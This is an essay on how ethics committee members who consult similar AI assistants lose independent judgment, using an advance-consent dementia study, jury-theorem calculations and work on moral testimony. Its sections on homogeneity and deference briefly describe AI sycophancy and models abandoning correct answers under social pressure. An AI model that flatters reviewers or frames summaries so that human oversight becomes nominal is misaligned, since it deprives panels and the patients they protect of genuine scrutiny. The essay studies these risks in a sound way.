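# Keeping human moral review independent when the reviewers consult AI systems

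## What is independent moral review, and how could AI weaken it?

Moral review is the examination of a moral claim or proposal by people with authority to accept, reject or amend it. Research ethics committees do it before a hospital tests a new drug on patients, and legislators do it when they consider a bill to permit assisted dying. Both may consult ethicists, who also count as reviewers in this report.

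Biomedical research probably has the most formal version of independent moral review. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of committee that oversee it: institutional review boards protect human participants, biosafety committees oversee work with engineered genetic material, and animal care committees check the treatment of laboratory animals. Most members are not ethics specialists. Joel Seah, a doctoral candidate in bioethics at the National University of Singapore, says in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025) that review boards typically seat clinicians, scientists, lawyers, religious leaders or lay people, and that many have no research ethicist or moral philosopher.

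Institutions seek a second judgment on a proposal because the proposer is badly placed to be its only judge. The investigator wants the study to go ahead, and has often worked on the argument for so long that they no longer notice its gaps. The people who will bear the risk also had no say in choosing the investigator, so someone should review the plan on their behalf. This review can still fail. Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in 2001 in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and Hosseini and colleagues recount that federal investigations traced her death partly to an inadequate review of the literature on the study drug's risks. Both the investigator and the review board, which was meant to catch such gaps but missed this one, took some of the blame.

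### Three kinds of independence

Committee rules on independence usually mean organisational independence, where the reviewer has no stake in the outcome. American biosafety committees must include at least two local people with no tie to the institution. In interviews for *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, ethics committee members in Tanzania named operational independence as one of the things that make review accountable.

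Causal independence is a different property, which a reviewer has when the source of the argument under review did not produce her judgment. Producing a judgment means more than influencing it, since every reviewer reads the proposal and a good proposal ought to change some minds. A reviewer loses causal independence when the source of the argument also supplies her assessment of it.

A panel of reviewers is statistically independent if one reviewer's error does not make another's more likely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on AI and forecasting, gives the standard reason for wanting this: averaging forecasts tends to cancel errors made in different directions, while errors in the same direction accumulate. Applying this reasoning to moral review assumes that moral judgments can be mistaken, at least in the fairly weak sense that a reviewer errs if she overlooks a consideration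 that would have changed her mind.

Reviewers can easily have one of these properties without the others. A committee member who telephones the applicant, asks what to make of the protocol and repeats the answer at the meeting is giving the applicant's judgment, even if she has no shares or friends in the laboratory. If eleven members all learned their ethics from one charismatic teacher, they will share the teacher's blind spots, even if none of them has spoken to the applicant. A conflict-of-interest form would not reveal either problem.

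### A panel with an AI assistant to hand

Suppose an eleven-member panel has to decide whether people with early dementia may consent, while they still understand what they are signing, to being enrolled in studies after they lose the capacity to agree. The research group submits a moral case for the policy, written by an AI system. The case is that competent adults may make plans that bind their own future, that nobody can study late dementia without participants who have it, and that a ban would override the considered wishes of people who want to help. There are also serious objections. The later patient may pull away from a needle she once agreed to. She may no longer care about whatever moved her to sign, and she cannot withdraw from the study in the way other participants can.

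Before the meeting, about half the members ask an AI assistant (a general-purpose language model that they can question in ordinary words) about the case. The panel is organisationally independent because no member has any stake in the research. Whether it is also causally and statistically independent depends on the answers those members received.

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text. The developer then adjusts the model using example answers and ratings of its own answers until it behaves as a helpful assistant. Millions of people use the same finished model, which favours the replies that training made most probable, so people who ask similar questions tend to get similar answers.

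Models' tendency to give similar answers is easy to see when any answer would do. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories to pick any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time. Parikh could compare the models' answers with records of what people say in 20 categories, and in 18 of them the models' answers varied less than people's.

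Researchers disagree about where the sameness comes from. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, blame both next-word prediction, which smooths over outliers, and training text that overrepresents dominant cultures. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, have experimental support for part of that. They fine-tuned a raw model on examples that taught it only the format of a metaphor, and found that it already favoured one comparison for four of five topics. A single example of a bizarre comparison (time as a sandwich) did not change this. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) puts more weight on product choices, such as settings that suppress randomness and the uniform instructions that companies attach to their assistants, and denies that bland answers are mathematically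 inevitable. The dispute matters less for the dementia panel, because a busy member who types a question into the standard product gets the defaults, whatever their cause.

### How the argument can return as the reviewer's opinion

Hosseini and colleagues warn that if one company's models help both to prepare applications to ethics committees and to review them, the feedback could be overly favourable. Such "echo chambers", they write, could weaken the scrutiny of risky or novel proposals.

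In the dementia case, this would happen without anyone intending it. A member pastes the submission into the assistant that the research group used and asks whether the reasoning is sound. Even if the assistant has no record of writing the text, it has the same trained tendencies about which considerations are important, so it will probably approve of the submission's reasons and overlook the same objections. Although the member has never met the research group, the opinion she brings to the meeting comes from the same source as the argument.

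That prediction is about moral advice, but the closest measurements cover open-ended questions in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 such questions and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers exceeded 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. This figure probably overstates the repetition. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) showed that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing plainly different ideas also score above 0.8, because they answer the same question. After correcting for this, the paper still found some excess similarity.

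Institutional habit makes this problem worse. Thomas Harter, who chairs a review board in the Emplify Health system, told Kusterbeck that investigators count on the board to catch ethical errors, while the board counts on investigators to have done sound work. If investigators and the board both use AI assistants, each can believe that the other did the thinking.

Now suppose the member uses a rival company's assistant. Her judgment no longer comes directly from the source of the argument, but she may still receive the same reasons, because developers train on overlapping text by similar methods. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested something close to this. They gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and for some cases asked which moral principles lay behind the verdict. On everyday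 questions of right and wrong, two models' choices of principles overlapped by 0.687 on average, against 0.420 for two human annotators (1 would mean identical choices). On questions of justice, the overlaps were nearly equal, at 0.760 for models and 0.727 for humans. There were only five human annotators, three to a case, so the exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) also found a shared preference. They gave 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit advice forums to models from three developers, and the models from all three tended to choose options that served exploration and personal growth over those that served kindness and connection to others. Nobody has checked whether such a preference carries over to research ethics. If it did, a panel could not avoid it by switching among those developers' models.

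*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), however, cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. Models can disagree on individual verdicts and still lean the same way on average, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence of overlap. But the low agreement suggests that the overlap in the study by Machidon and colleagues, who selected short and clear cases, may shrink on a question as contested as advance consent.

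The wider claim that all models give similar answers is also in doubt. Jiang and colleagues reported that 25 models, asked for a metaphor about time, produced just two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found that 80.5% of responses compared time to a river, while the rest were spread across many other metaphors, including sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, and they found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. A reviewer who asks an assistant for the strongest minority view may therefore well get one, but should expect the most common answer when asking only whether the case is sound.

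A committee member can also lose independence without asking the AI for an opinion. Suppose she asks for a summary of a long submission, and it covers autonomy, scientific need and safeguards but leaves out the patient who resists the procedure she once agreed to. The member then reasons for herself and can sincerely say that nobody told her what to think. Hosseini and colleagues worry about a factual version of this problem, in which an AI-generated summary of drug safety data plays down a risk. *Polistemics* (2026), a study of language models as sources of political information, describes how a model that sits between citizens and the original sources frames an issue by what it selects and stresses. The study is about politics, but the same framing can affect any reader who does not go back to the original, and committee members are short of time.

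AI can also influence panel members who never consult it, because a colleague may persuade them with a point she got from her assistant. This is fine in itself, since panels meet so that good arguments can spread, but members may mistake a repeated point for independent agreement. If three members separately raise the same point, a fourth will reasonably assume that each of them noticed it, when all three may have read it in nearly identical AI replies. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) makes a parallel observation about panels of AI agents, where agreement may carry little independent evidence and fast exchange can amplify an early mistake. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) extends the concern to people, suggesting that if AI output informs human referees of scientific papers, their opinions could become uniform even though humans write every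 review. The paper treats this as an open question and calls for user studies.

In the minutes, all of these cases look like ordinary approval by eleven people. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight", meaning that a human reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment* even argues that, in research ethics, adding human reviewers to an AI process can increase the danger. One reason it gives is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If a member starts out doubtful, a sycophantic assistant may repeat her doubts back to her. The panel's errors would then be less alike, but the assistant would still not be a check on her judgment.

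### Why a moral mistake is harder to catch

Forecasters who rely on a bad model find out when the election happens or the price moves. They can record how often the model is wrong and trust it less next time. Factual errors in ethics review sometimes come to light in a similar way, when someone is injured. But Hosseini and colleagues point out that committees do not publish applications or decisions, so even these errors can stay hidden.

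For the moral part of the question, there may be no later result that would reveal a mistake. Whether the drug in the dementia study works has no bearing on whether it was right to hold people to a signature they no longer remember. A patient's distress is some evidence, but it will not settle the dispute, because defenders of the policy expected some distress and thought it was outweighed. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog writes in *Can AI do philosophy?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, that the biggest obstacle to getting good philosophy out of AI is that the answers are generally unverifiable. Most reviewers also cannot fall back on training. Doctors who use AI in the clinic usually have the education to question its advice, as Seah remarked to Kusterbeck, whereas board members may lack the expertise to question its ethics.

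A panel that cannot check its verdicts against outcomes has to rely heavily on agreement among its members, and a shared adviser can make them agree even when the argument is bad. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about agreement among AIs, arguing that if several models trained to do philosophy converge on an answer, that is a reason to think they are tracking the truth. That argument is sound within limits, and the post applies it to systems that reason in very different ways. But models with common training are also likely to converge, even on a wrong answer. Before the dementia panel treats matching advice from two assistants as confirmation, it needs some reason to believe they would have disagreed if the case for that advice had been bad.

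## How much is a panel's agreement worth when its members share an adviser?

The usual reason for trusting a panel's agreement goes back to a theorem about majority voting that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member must have the same chance of being right, that chance must be better than one half, and whether one member is right must have no bearing on whether another is. Among odd-sized groups, which avoid ties, a larger group is then more likely than a smaller one to reach a correct majority, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the members to repeated tosses of one coin that is biased towards the truth.

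For this to work, members need only be slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculates that 250 voters who are each right 51% of the time produce a correct majority 62% of the time, and that 10,000 such voters do so 98% of the time. Suppose the eleven members of the dementia panel are each right 60% of the time. The majority will then be correct 75.3% of the time. A lopsided vote is stronger evidence. If approval and rejection were equally likely to be correct before the vote, a nine-to-two verdict would have a 94.5% chance of being correct.

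This arithmetic multiplies one member's chance of being right by another's, which is valid only if the members are independent. Estlund gives the example of a voter who always copies another. If each is right half the time, both are right together half the time, not a quarter of the time as multiplication would suggest, and the copier's vote adds no evidence.

### Why members err together without conferring

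A secret ballot prevents panel members' votes from influencing one another, but it does not ensure that their opinions are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, explain that opinions that never influence one another can still be correlated because something else influences them all. In one of their examples, sunny weather makes every juror see more good in the defendant, so one vote for "innocent" makes another more likely even if the jurors have never spoken. Lying witnesses whom the whole jury hears have a similar effect, as does an adviser whom several members consult. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that if most people blindly follow the same opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than that leader.

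Theorists have modelled this dependence in at least two ways. Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, allowed any two voters to be correlated and showed that a version of Condorcet's result still holds if the average correlation is limited. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, introduced the opinion-leader model, in which each voter copies a leader with some fixed probability and otherwise votes on her own judgment. Correlations conveniently summarise how much a panel loses through dependence. The opinion-leader model takes more work but also shows what the panel does when the adviser is wrong.

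### The effective number of reviewers

Variance is a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. If each member's errors have variance v, the share of mistaken votes on a panel of n independent members has variance v/n, so it becomes steadier as the panel grows. Now let every pair of members have an error correlation r, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The variance becomes v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because each member's mistakes tend to bring the other n − 1 members' mistakes with them. A panel of m independent members would fluctuate by the same amount if

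m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

and this m is the effective number of reviewers. For eleven members it is about 3.7 at r = 0.2 and about 1.3 at r = 0.77.

The formula comes from survey research, where people interviewed in the same village tend to give similar answers. According to a handbook from the UN Statistics Division, the statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965 for the factor by which a complex sampling plan inflates the variance of an estimate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied Kish's formula to panels of AI models and pointed out that a panel's effective number of members cannot exceed 1/r, however large the panel. At r = 0.2 the limit is five, and doubling the dementia panel to 22 members would raise its effective number only from 3.7 to 4.2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent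 Sources*, reached a similar conclusion about information sources in general and described the upper limits as "remarkably low".

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges. They warn that the effective number does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also does not show which mistakes the members share, which matters a great deal for moral review.

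### Eleven members and one adviser

The eleven members from the earlier example, who are each right 60% of the time, now share an adviser who is right 70% of the time. On any question, each member has an even chance of following the adviser and otherwise relies on her own judgment, which is still right 60% of the time.

When the adviser is right, a member can be right by following the adviser (50%) or by relying on her own judgment and getting the answer (half of 60%, or 30%). Each member is therefore right 80% of the time, and a majority of eleven such members is right 98.8% of the time. When the adviser is wrong, a member is right only if she relies on her own judgment and gets the answer. That happens 30% of the time, so a majority of the eleven is right 7.8% of the time.

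Weighting the two cases by how often they occur shows that consulting an adviser more accurate than themselves makes the individual members more accurate but the panel less accurate. An individual member is now right 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of the time, up from 60%. The majority is right 0.7 × 98.8% + 0.3 × 7.8% = 71.5% of the time, down from 75.3%.

The adviser would have to be right about 74% of the time for the panel to be as accurate as it would be without one. That is close to the independent panel's own accuracy, because a panel that follows one source this closely has mostly replaced its combined judgment with that source's. An adviser who is more accurate than every individual member may therefore still make the panel less accurate.

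The result depends heavily on how often members follow. The table keeps the adviser at 70% and varies only that.

| How often members follow | Each member right | Majority right when adviser is right | Majority right when adviser is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| One time in four | 62.5% | 92.2% | 36.7% | 75.5% |
| Half the time | 65% | 98.8% | 7.8% | 71.5% |
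| Always | 70% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The row for one time in four is the most worrying, at least for anyone hoping to spot the problem from results, because overall accuracy has hardly changed while the panel's ability to correct the adviser has fallen by half.

A larger panel would not help. In *To Lead or to be Led*, Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024) derived the rate of following below which a very large group still finds the correct answer when its leader is wrong. That rate is one in six for members who are right 60% of the time. Above it, a member is right less than half the time whenever the adviser is wrong. Condorcet's theorem then works in reverse, and Goodin and Estlund observe that majorities of such voters are virtually certain to be incorrect. A thousand members who followed the adviser half the time would be right in almost exactly the 70% of cases where the adviser was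 right, which is slightly worse than eleven members would do. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove, on more realistic premises than Condorcet's, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. The larger group is not better here, because the adviser's mistakes make members wrong too often to satisfy those premises.

### What a lopsided vote tells an outsider

Suppose the advised panel, whose members follow the adviser half the time, approves the dementia policy by nine votes to two. That decision has a 77.5% chance of being correct, compared with 94.5% for the same vote from the independent panel, even though the advised members are individually more accurate. A unanimous vote has a 91.0% chance of being correct from the advised panel and 98.9% from the independent one. Kohli measured a similar shortfall on a language task with nine AI models as judges. When all nine agreed,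 they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas the expected rate under independent voting was 99.99%.

The tally is little help in telling good advice from bad. On average, 8.8 of the eleven members vote correctly when the adviser is right, and 7.7 vote for the mistake when it is wrong, so a vote of eight to three fits either case. Goodin and Estlund make a related point about elections: a 60–40 result suggests that average voter competence is either 0.60 or 0.40, but not which.

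A better adviser therefore improves the panel's overall accuracy but not its ability to catch the adviser's mistakes. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, the panel that follows it half the time would be right 89.7% of the time, far more often than the independent panel. It would still catch only 7.8% of the adviser's mistakes, because that figure depends on how often members follow the adviser and how good their own judgment is. A committee with a long queue of routine protocols might reasonably accept that tradeoff, since it would make fewer mistakes in total.

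An assistant similar to the one that wrote the dementia submission will probably approve it, so a panel that consults such an assistant is useful only if it can catch mistaken approvals. When the assistant approves a bad argument, a panel whose members follow the assistant half the time lets the argument through 92% of the time.

You would not see this from the effective number of reviewers. When members follow the adviser half the time, their errors have a correlation of about 0.23, which makes the panel equivalent to 3.3 independent reviewers. Three independent reviewers who are each right 65% of the time would reach a correct majority 71.8% of the time, so the comparison is quite fair for overall accuracy. But their majority would be right just as often when the adviser was wrong.

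An average correlation can also mislead because it doesn't show which members follow the assistant. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of AI judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. Something similar can happen on a human panel. If five members of the dementia panel always follow the assistant and the other six never consult it, the average correlation drops to 0.18 and the effective number rises to 3.9. When the assistant is wrong, however, the panel now reaches the right decision only if all six of the others are right, which happens 4.7% of the time, even though both measures appear to have improved.

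### Consulting an adviser without copying it

Members in this model follow the adviser at random, with no sense of when it is likely to be wrong. Estlund argues that deference can be more discerning. His example is a voter who sides with the editorials of the *New York Times* seven times out of ten. She may think she knows when to reject its advice but do no better than if she had picked the three disagreements at random. Another voter, who agrees with the paper just as often, may have learned to detect its blind spots or the commercial pressures on it. Estlund calls the first kind of deference blind and shows that it nearly always destroys independence, while the second kind need not.

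He also gives a test, under which deference does not by itself violate independence if each voter is right at least as often as she agrees with the leader. The test assumes that the leader and voters are right at least half the time, and that voters agree with the leader at least half the time. Members who follow the adviser half the time fail the test because they are right only 65% of the time but agree with the adviser 77% of the time (always when following, and 54% of the time when judging for themselves).

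To show that deference and independence can coexist, Estlund describes a leader who is right 80% of the time and two voters who each agree with the leader 60% of the time. The voters would be right 55% of the time without deference and are right 60% of the time with it. Learning that one voter is right doesn't change the other's 60% chance of being right, so Condorcet's theorem still applies to them, and with a better result than without deference.

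Estlund's example is sound, but real cases like it may be hard to find. His voters are right more often when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong, which by itself tends to make them right or wrong together. Their votes are independent overall only because an opposite tendency offsets this when the leader is right. Each voter is then right 62.5% of the time in general, but only 52% of the time if the other voter is right. Estlund admits that such offsetting would be odd in real voting and offers a second set of figures meant to avoid it. Some offsetting remains in those figures, however, because when the leader is wrong, a voter is right 50% of the time in general but 47.5% of the time if the other voter is right. As long as the voters' accuracy depends on the leader's, their votes can't be independent overall without some offsetting.

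A more plausible way for members to consult an adviser and stay independent is to be right as often when the adviser is wrong as when it is right. A member who meets this demanding standard has learned from the adviser without becoming more likely to repeat its mistakes, and a panel of such members would keep its full power to correct the adviser.

### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody can measure how often ethics committee members are right, so the 60% and 70% are invented. The model is useful for showing the direction of the effects, but its exact figures, including the break-even point of 74%, should not be applied to any actual panel.

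Real members also differ in ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better, since adding less competent members can make the majority less accurate. When a panel shares an assistant, its accuracy depends heavily on who follows the advice. If the weakest members rely on it most and the strongest keep to their own judgment, the panel may lose less accuracy than the model suggests. A panel whose only ethicist also defers could lose more.

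The model also assumes that members' own mistakes are independent of the adviser's. Some moral questions are probably difficult for everyone. If the adviser goes wrong mainly on those, an independent panel would catch fewer than 75.3% of its mistakes, and the gap between that figure and 7.8% would be smaller.

The model panel's largest omission is discussion. Members of a real panel argue before they vote, and a single member who has noticed that the later patient may pull away from the needle can persuade ten others. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) finds that discussion before a vote generally improves majority decisions and reduces, among other voting failures, the overcounting of widespread evidence. This matters when members share an adviser, because those who repeat the same AI reply may discover by talking that they have only one piece of evidence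 among them.

By this reasoning, the 7.8% is too low for a panel that deliberates well. But the same paper identifies four kinds of case in which discussion makes majorities worse, and the encyclopedia notes that groups whose members already reason alike gain little from discussion. If every member arrives with the same summary from the same assistant, perhaps none of them will have the missing objection to share.

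### What "right" could mean in moral review

All of these results assume that the question has a correct answer before anyone votes. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls this the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. Many people, including some members of ethics committees, doubt that moral questions have such answers.

According to the encyclopedia, the moral facts that jury theorems assume can be ones a society has constructed, as long as it constructed them before the panel's decision. They need not hold everywhere or exist apart from human attitudes. But the theorems are incompatible with the view that a verdict is right because the panel reached it by a proper procedure, which implies that a panel that follows its procedure cannot be mistaken.

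A sceptic about moral truth could probably accept a standard between these positions. On this standard, a verdict is right if the members would endorse it after learning the relevant facts, hearing the strongest objections and taking enough time to reflect. A member votes wrongly if she would have changed her vote under those conditions. She can accept that she might fail to act on her own considered values without believing in anything beyond them. The standard is also fixed before the vote, because it depends on what members would conclude under those conditions, not on what they actually decide.

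The same calculation applies if all eleven members would reach the same verdict on reflection. The assistant might mistakenly leave out the patient who resists, for example. Members who would have rejected the policy if they had considered her would then all vote to approve it, because they read similar answers.

If members would still disagree after reflection, there is no single answer for everyone to get right, and the exact percentages no longer apply. But each member can still vote against her own considered view, and a shared adviser will tend to push members towards the same answer whatever their considered views are. Condorcet's claim about size is harder to defend here, because adding a member may change what the panel would endorse. The claim would need a standard that doesn't depend on who sits on the panel, such as the reflective judgment of the wider community.

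The adviser could also change what members care about, and therefore what they would endorse on reflection. Some of this change is learning. But the imagined reflection has to include the objections the adviser left out as well as the arguments it gave, or the standard could shift to fit whatever the adviser recommends.

Someone who rejects every standard of this kind can still apply the effective-number formula to votes instead of errors, because Kish's survey statistics needed no notion of a correct opinion. If a panel's job is to represent a community's considered opinion, eleven members whose votes have a correlation of 0.2 do so about as precisely as 3.7 people who decided independently.

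## Does it matter where a reviewer's argument came from if the argument is good?

The voting calculation covers only panel members' votes, but members also give reasons, which their colleagues can assess without knowing who thought of them. Suppose a member of the dementia panel objects that the later patient cannot withdraw from the study as other participants can. When a colleague asks where she got the idea, she admits that an AI assistant suggested it. Her answer doesn't change the patient's situation, so the objection is as strong as it was before.

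Rejecting a claim because of its source, without looking at its support, is known in logic as the genetic fallacy. Philosophers who write about deference mostly agree that this is a mistake. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, counts a belief as deferential only if someone else's opinion sustains it. A person who takes advice, sees the reason behind it and now believes for that reason is not deferring. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, compares such advice to a ladder that one kicks away after use. If the adviser later changes her mind, that alone gives the other person no reason to change hers.

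Agreement among reviewers is also not suspicious by itself. Eleven careful people who read the same protocol and weigh the same considerations should reach similar conclusions, just as eleven accountants should reach the same total. A panel that valued independence for its own sake would be rewarding confused reasoning.

Reviewers have never been strictly independent. Committee members learn from the same few textbooks and guidelines. Legislators vote on bills that their staff summarised and lobbyists helped to draft. Whole populations have taken their moral premises from shared religious traditions for centuries. If none of this disqualifies a reviewer, it is fair to ask why consulting a shared AI assistant should.

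I think this case succeeds for any argument that a reviewer has checked from end to end, but reviewers rarely do that.

### What reading an argument cannot reveal

The dementia panel can test parts of the submission for themselves. For example, they can check the claim that adults may bind their own future against familiar cases such as mortgages and marriages. But they mostly have to trust the claim that nobody can study late dementia without participants who have it. They also can't tell by rereading the submission whether it is complete, because each step can be sound while the consideration that would defeat the conclusion is missing.

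To judge whether an argument is complete, a reviewer has to ask who looked for objections and how many separate searches there were. The answers are evidence about the argument, though not part of it. Suppose a reviewer thinks an argument is 50% likely to be complete, and her adviser is three times as likely to call an argument complete when it is as when it isn't. The adviser's endorsement raises her estimate to 75%. An endorsement from a second, independent adviser of the same quality raises it to 90%, but hearing the first adviser's endorsement again through a colleague leaves it at 75%. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein mocks a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. Panel members would be doing much the same if they compared notes and were reassured that all their assistants approved.

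A well-written justification is weak evidence that its author, human or AI, weighed the reasons in it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some of the 13 language models it examined gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices that reflected much cruder moral reasoning. Such a justification may still be sound, but a reviewer impressed by its care should not assume that the same care went into the verdict. She may not know that a model wrote it. Participants in *A moral Turing test* (2026) could tell human justifications from AI ones more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time.

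The comparison with staff and lobbyists is partly right. If forty legislators repeat one lobbyist's memo, they have contributed one opinion, and that was a problem long before AI. But legislators usually know what a lobbyist wants and can discount it, and another lobbyist is often paid to argue the opposite. A textbook is public, so a critic who finds a mistake in it can warn every reader, but an assistant replies to each member in private, and two members may not realise they received the same reply. Staff normally work for one side, whereas the same few models may serve the applicant, the reviewer, the lobbyist and the staffer who checks the lobbyist's figures. Tradition is the hardest case because it can shape a whole panel without anyone noticing, but an institution can seat people from different traditions.

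The dementia panel could still consult AI under this approach, but members would not be able to present an assistant's approval of the AI-written submission as a second opinion, count one point as three because three members got it from their assistants, or treat an AI summary as proof that nothing is missing. The member who raised the problem of withdrawal can keep using her objection, since anyone on the panel can check it against the protocol.

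### When every argument sounds convincing

Sometimes a reviewer reads an argument closely, finds no flaw and still doesn't believe the conclusion. The blogger Scott Alexander defends people in this position in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a history of the ancient world based on planetary catastrophes, and thought he was obviously correct. Rebuttals changed his mind, and replies to those rebuttals changed it back. He then read other fringe theories that were about as persuasive as Velikovsky's. They could not all be true, so he concluded that his own sense of being convinced was worthless in that field. He now sides with the field's professors and refuses to let arguments change his mind.

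Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response. A convincing argument should raise a reader's confidence only to the extent that true conclusions get convincing arguments more often than false ones do. Suppose an ordinary advocate can make a convincing case for 90% of true conclusions and 30% of false ones. A reader who starts at 50% confidence and is convinced by the advocate's case should move to 75%. If a more skilled advocate can make a convincing case for 80% of false conclusions and still 90% of true ones, she should move only to 53%. If both rates are 90%, she should stay at 50%. So the better an AI system gets at defending false conclusions, the less a reviewer learns from being convinced by it.

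Asking an assistant for a rebuttal usually puts the reviewer back where Alexander was with his second book. If she could not judge the original argument, she probably cannot judge an equally skilful reply to it. If the assistant can write a convincing rebuttal whether or not the argument is sound, neither the rebuttal nor an answer to it is evidence either way. She will stop when she runs out of time or reaches a conclusion she likes. A second assistant with similar training would not change this.

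An assistant may abandon a correct answer when told that others disagree. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models by telling them, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers when the hint was right and abandoned 31.8% of their right answers when it was wrong. On moral questions, the figures were nearly equal, at 36.8% and 37.1%. The moral result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models' first answers matched the benchmark's labels only about half the time, no better than guessing, and a model that is guessing has no basis for resisting a wrong hint. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also well behind today's. Still, a member who lets her assistant know which answer she hopes for should not read much into getting it.

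Alexander admits that learned helplessness has drawbacks. He thinks people who never develop it are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but also that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Moral reform depends on such people. A law student who commented under a 2019 repost of the essay gave an example that supports learned helplessness. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, and the student, who had been researching the history of eugenics, found the arguments for it very convincing. Pierce Butler, the only dissenter, wrote no opinion, so we don't know whether he had a good rebuttal. He was right to dissent even if he had none.

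The dementia panel also has no equivalent of the archaeology professors, because ethicists disagree about advance consent. If the panel declines to act on the argument, it therefore falls back on existing rules, which harm future patients if they block research those patients need. A member who can't refute the submission but isn't convinced by it could reasonably support something smaller and easier to reverse, such as a study that only observes patients.

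By Alexander's reasoning, members should not change their votes because of an argument they cannot assess, whether an assistant wrote it for or against the policy. This means they should not use AI to decide between two arguments, but they can still ask it for considerations they can check by other means. For example, if an assistant mentions that patients may resist procedures they once agreed to, a member can call a dementia nurse and ask how often that happens.

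### What is missing when someone defers on a moral question

Many philosophers think there is something wrong with relying on a moral adviser even when the adviser is right. Howell imagined a phone app called Google Morals, which answers any moral question as readily as a map app gives directions. Few people mind relying on a map app, but Howell and many others feel that relying on Google Morals would be a mistake, though they disagree about why.

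Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, focuses on the purest case, in which an adviser gives a moral verdict without reasons and the listener simply trusts it. In her view, the listener may gain knowledge but will lack moral understanding, which she defines as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a policy is wrong can follow another person's explanation and explain it in her own words. She can also infer the verdict from the reasons, supply the reasons for a given verdict, and do both in similar cases.

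That last ability matters a great deal to a committee. Suppose a member votes against the dementia policy because her assistant told her to, and the assistant happens to be right. Next month another group proposes brain scans instead of injections, for patients who signed ten years earlier. She has to ask the assistant again, while a member who understood the first decision can work out which of its reasons still apply.

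Hills also connects understanding to moral credit. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Howell thinks people who rely on moral advice may lack more than understanding. In his view, a good person's beliefs, feelings and motives support one another, and a belief taken on trust may be cut off from the rest. A member could learn from an app that a patient's distress matters and remain unmoved by it. Hills replies that a trusted verdict can be the first step towards connecting belief with feeling and motive, and that people's own intuitions can be just as isolated.

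Other philosophers defend deference. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) points out that people ask friends for moral advice all the time, often for excellent reasons. Her example is a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They have a stake in the answer, so a friend's judgment may be better than theirs, and further reflection may only help them to rationalise what they want. Similarly, a doctor may ask a colleague to read an X-ray when the patient is her friend.

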